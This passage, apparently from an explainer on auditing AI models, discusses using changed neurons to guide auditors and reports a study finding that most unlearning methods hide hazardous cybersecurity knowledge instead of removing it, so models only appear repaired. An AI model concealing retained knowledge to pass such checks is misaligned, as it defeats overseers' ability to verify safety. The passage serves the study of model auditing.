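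An audit of this kind doesn't need a unique set of neurons, because one changed neuron with a revealing description can be enough for an auditor to work out what to test, even if hundreds of others contribute to the same behaviour. Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, because the behaviour could depend on many small changes that each look harmless.

The same comparison can expose a repair that only appears to work. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The models scored lower on the relevant questions, as intended, so the repair would have looked successful from their answers alone.
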